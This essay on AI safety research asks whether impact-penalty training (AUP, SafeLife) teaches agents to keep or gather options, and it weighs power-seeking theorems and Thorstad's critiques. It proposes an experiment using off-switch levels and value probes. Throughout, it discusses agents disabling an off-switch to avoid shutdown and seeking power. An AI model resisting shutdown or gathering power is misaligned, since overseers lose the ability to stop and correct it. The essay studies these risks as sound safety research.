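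The most plausible route to power-seeking is that an agent trained with a penalty learns "don't lose what I can do" instead of "don't change what I can do". This requires neither deception nor a new reward. In a world that changes only when the agent acts, the agent gains little by acting now, so an absolute penalty and a decrease-only penalty give nearly the same training, and the agent's reward would be nearly the same whichever habit it learned. But if someone is about to switch the agent off, avoiding change leads it to accept the shutdown, while avoiding loss leads it to disable the switch. The SafeLife tasks had no off-switch, so their results can't show which habit the agents learned.

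### Reasons to doubt it

Any capable planner has to learn which actions make which outcomes possible. Turner and colleagues cite 2002 work by Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, whose agents identified bottleneck states useful for many goals and headed for them, all without an impact penalty. An agent trained with a penalty should therefore be compared with the same agent trained on the same task without one. The penalty may add little to what that second agent knows.

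An absolute penalty also makes the agent less likely to repeat actions that raise the auxiliary values, so it trains the agent not to use its knowledge of how to raise them. A decrease-only penalty does not do this. Neither penalty can discourage an action that the agent never tries in training.

*RLVP* (2026) trained agents with a different kind of penalty, for breaking rules that a program can check. When the penalty was the only training signal, the success rate fell to zero in every run because the agents settled into doing nothing useful. This suggests that a penalty alone teaches almost the opposite of gathering options, and that any drive to gather them would have to come from the task reward or from something added later.

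An agent can represent its abilities accurately without wanting to increase them. A night guard who knows which rooms contain valuables can protect them better. He could also use that knowledge to steal, but he would need a motive.

Turner's views on reward complicate both sides of the argument. He had described AUP as removing an agent's incentive to gain power, but in 2022 he argued that trained agents don't generally come to seek reward. As Turner and Tadepalli summarize it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), reward changes the network during training, and so affects how the agent behaves in new situations, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will reliably pursue reward there.

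Training an agent with an impact penalty therefore needn't make it want low impact, just as a bonus for options needn't make it want options. Suppose an agent has learned to walk around the green patterns in SafeLife. It may have learned to avoid green cells, to move as little as possible, to keep its abilities steady, or to avoid whatever has been lowering its reward. These habits look much alike on the training levels, and none of them is a tendency to increase its abilities. If the designer removes the penalty, an agent that learned to avoid whatever lowered its reward has no further reason to be careful, while the other habits might survive.

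### The same errors, with different consequences

Learned values contain errors, and the effect of an error depends on how the agent's reward uses the value. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be too high by about 1.54 on average. An agent that maximizes its estimated average value picks that action, so it tends to move to states whose value it overestimates. This gets worse if the agent keeps moving towards unfamiliar states, where its estimates are least reliable.

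A penalty depends on the errors in two estimates. If a harmless action has the same true value as doing nothing and both estimates have errors of this size, the absolute difference between the estimates still averages about 1.13. The agent is penalized for an effect that doesn't exist, so noisy estimates push it towards inaction, which is useless but less dangerous than pursuing an imaginary gain.

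A penalty fails more seriously when the network has learned almost nothing about a goal and estimates the same value for it in every state. The differences in value that the penalty measures are then all zero, so the agent can destroy its ability to achieve that goal without being penalized. A flat estimate is harmless in an agent that maximizes it, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one state over another.

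| Error in the estimates | Agent rewarded for raising them | Agent penalized for changing them |
|---|---|---|
| The value is the same everywhere | Has no reason to prefer any state | Can cause damage without a penalty |
| Random noise | Chases gains that don't exist | Pays for harmless actions and tends to do nothing |
| One state looks far too good | Heads for that state | Avoids it if gains count, but may hesitate to leave it if only losses count |

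The last entry follows from the stepwise baseline. A decrease-only penalty doesn't penalize the agent for entering the overestimated state. Once the agent is there, leaving looks like a loss compared with doing nothing, which appears to preserve a high value.

A penalized agent also exploits estimation errors when it chooses between similar routes. If ten routes to the goal are equally quick and equally damaging, it takes the one with the lowest estimated penalty, which is probably an underestimate. If the true change in value is 3 on every route and the estimated penalties have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the chosen route will be only about 1.5 on average. More optimization therefore makes both uses less reliable. The penalized agent can at least choose to do nothing, provided that is safe.

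Harder auxiliary rewards in SafeLife were mostly associated with more side effects, possibly because the agent learned their values poorly. Better value estimates would reduce this problem, but they would also be more useful to an agent acting to increase those values.

### What the power-seeking theorems count

Several theorems show that most reward functions favour power-seeking, but what this implies about a trained agent without its penalty depends on the meaning of "most". Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the meaning with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end with the player killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and surviving to eat a fruit is best in the other four.

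The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* generalize this count. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of every option that a second state offers, and perhaps more, at least as many rearrangements give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Under further conditions on the environment, the best policies for most rearrangements keep options open and avoid shutdown.

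These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments, and the count weights every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function and that learned policies are rarely optimal. The count is especially weak evidence about AUP, because an AUP reward is tied to a particular comparison between acting and doing nothing. If someone shuffled its rewards among the states, the result would no longer be an impact penalty, so the original may not favour gaining options even though most shuffled versions do.

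The 2022 extension drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-making process retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its inputs can turn every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If there are n separate ways to do this, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects items from many rooms. Suppose the agent receives a reward for the items it holds at the end, and the first room contains only a key. An agent that values the key most may stay there. If the designer swaps the key's reward with that of a sword in another room, an agent that has explored far enough will leave to fetch the sword. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room,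 so no choice of item rewards could retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce power-seeking agents.

An effective penalty makes training less retargetable. In the small AUP grids, an agent with a penalty weight above 1 never reached its goal, and moving the goal would presumably not have changed that. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't apply to processes that can't be retargeted. If the designer removes the penalty and keeps training, the process becomes retargetable again, and the agent is in the same situation as any other agent trained on a task reward. The theorem gives some reason to expect power-seeking from capable agents in that situation, but no reason to expect more of it from an agent that once had a penalty.

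In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The goals "don't change what I can do" and "don't lose what I can do" would both be nearly consistent with training in a static world, but only the second leads the agent to avoid shutdown. The theorem doesn't establish which of them a particular network will learn, since that depends on the network and its training.

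### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems will disempower humanity. He objects partly that they assume almost nothing about the designer. In his example, someone is deciding whether to help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Shuffling the true moral values of these actions would usually make helping her the wrong choice, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

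*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the objection more general. An agent acts on the values it has, so facts about rearrangements of those values don't directly predict what it will do. Those facts would matter if training could easily have produced the rearranged values instead, but someone would have to show that it could. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, and Thorstad replies that this goes far beyond what they proved.

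Thorstad also questions how the theorems represent shutdown. They usually treat it as a single state with no way out, so few goals favour it. He imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents should now want to enter Dreamland. If they would, designers have an easy way to make agents stop. But if a sensible agent would see little difference between the dream states, then counting states was already a poor way to predict its behaviour.

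The same trick works on an impact penalty with random goals. If Dreamland has 100 states and the agent can stay in any of them, its POWER there is about 0.99, compared with ⅔ in a room with two lasting options. Suppose the agent will enter Dreamland unless it disables a switch. Disabling the switch would then lower the value the agent can attain for most random goals, so even a decrease-only penalty discourages it. The penalty and the theorems face the same objection because both average over goals in which any state could be important. A penalty based on auxiliary goals about objects and activities would be less vulnerable to this trick.

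Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand human aims too well to pursue a badly specified goal. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it gave sensible moral reasons for refusing. The answer shows that the model can represent those reasons, but it is much weaker evidence that they would guide its actions over a long task. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and says that critics can't assume the motivation will be missing, but we can't assume it will be present either.

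Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea often has little predictive value, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He considers it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. A SafeLife agent never has such a chance, so its behaviour is weak evidence about agents that do.

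### An experiment that could settle it

No published study appears to have tested whether training with an impact penalty makes an agent more likely to gather options after the penalty is removed. Nobody appears to have looked inside such an agent for an estimate of its ability across many goals, either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the usual behavioural tests for power-seeking in language models, such as checking whether a model overwrites a command to shut itself down. These tests can't separate the effect of an earlier penalty from everything else the model has learned.

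*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a closer design. It trains agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, changes the goal between stages, and measures which objects the agents prefer afterwards. It compares agents whose first goals differ in one feature to measure how much that feature still affects their preferences. A similar comparison could measure how much of an impact penalty's effect remains after later training.

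The environment should be small enough for researchers to calculate every optimal value exactly. It should contain keys, tools and closing doors that the task doesn't require, and using them should slightly reduce the agent's reward, so that an indifferent agent would leave them alone. Comparing six groups of agents would distinguish between the main explanations.

| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
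| Task reward only | Measures how much an ordinary agent gathers options |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen network | Tests the effect of the penalty alone |
| Penalty from a network that shares layers with the policy | Tests the penalty and sharing together |
| Shared layers that learn auxiliary values, with no penalty | Tests the effect of sharing alone |
| Random penalty of the same average size | Checks whether any penalty has the same effect |
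| Bonus for average auxiliary value | Confirms that the test can detect option-gathering |

The researchers should train separate groups of agents with absolute and decrease-only penalties, then remove the penalties. They would first test the agents without further training, in levels with an off-switch, which the agents would not have seen before. They would then continue training on the task reward alone. Finally, they would add a small reward for gaining options and measure how quickly each group learned to gain them. The experiment would need many training runs and many sets of levels, since AUP's results in SafeLife varied a lot between sets.

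It would be direct evidence for the concern if agents with a separate penalty network gathered more unneeded keys than ordinary agents as soon as the penalty was removed. If they gathered no more at first but learned faster once options brought reward, the penalty would have given them useful knowledge but no motive to seek power. If only the agents with shared layers learned faster, whether or not they had received a penalty, the designer could avoid the problem by keeping the networks separate. Researchers could use the off-switch to test whether agents trained with a decrease-only penalty resist shutdown more than the others.

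A probe could test for the knowledge more directly. *Value Probes* (2026) fits a simple linear function that predicts a value from a frozen language model's internal activity. Each probe concerns one chosen behaviour, such as one a tester wants to learn how to trigger. In the proposed experiment, the probe would instead predict the agent's average optimal value over many goals not used in training.

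A probe could succeed just by detecting the agent's position and estimating the value from that, so the researchers should compare situations that differ only in what the agent can do, such as standing on the same square with and without a key. They should also fit probes to ordinary agents and to untrained networks. To find out whether the information guides behaviour, they could shift the network's activity in the direction associated with higher average value and see whether the agent becomes more likely to pick up keys.

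The answer for small agents might not carry over to language models. A language model is trained on text about money, keys and off-switches before any penalty applies, so the penalty probably adds little to what it has already learned about power. For these models, it would be more useful to test whether the restraint they learn under a penalty lasts after the penalty ends, and whether they have learned to avoid gaining power or only to avoid losing it.
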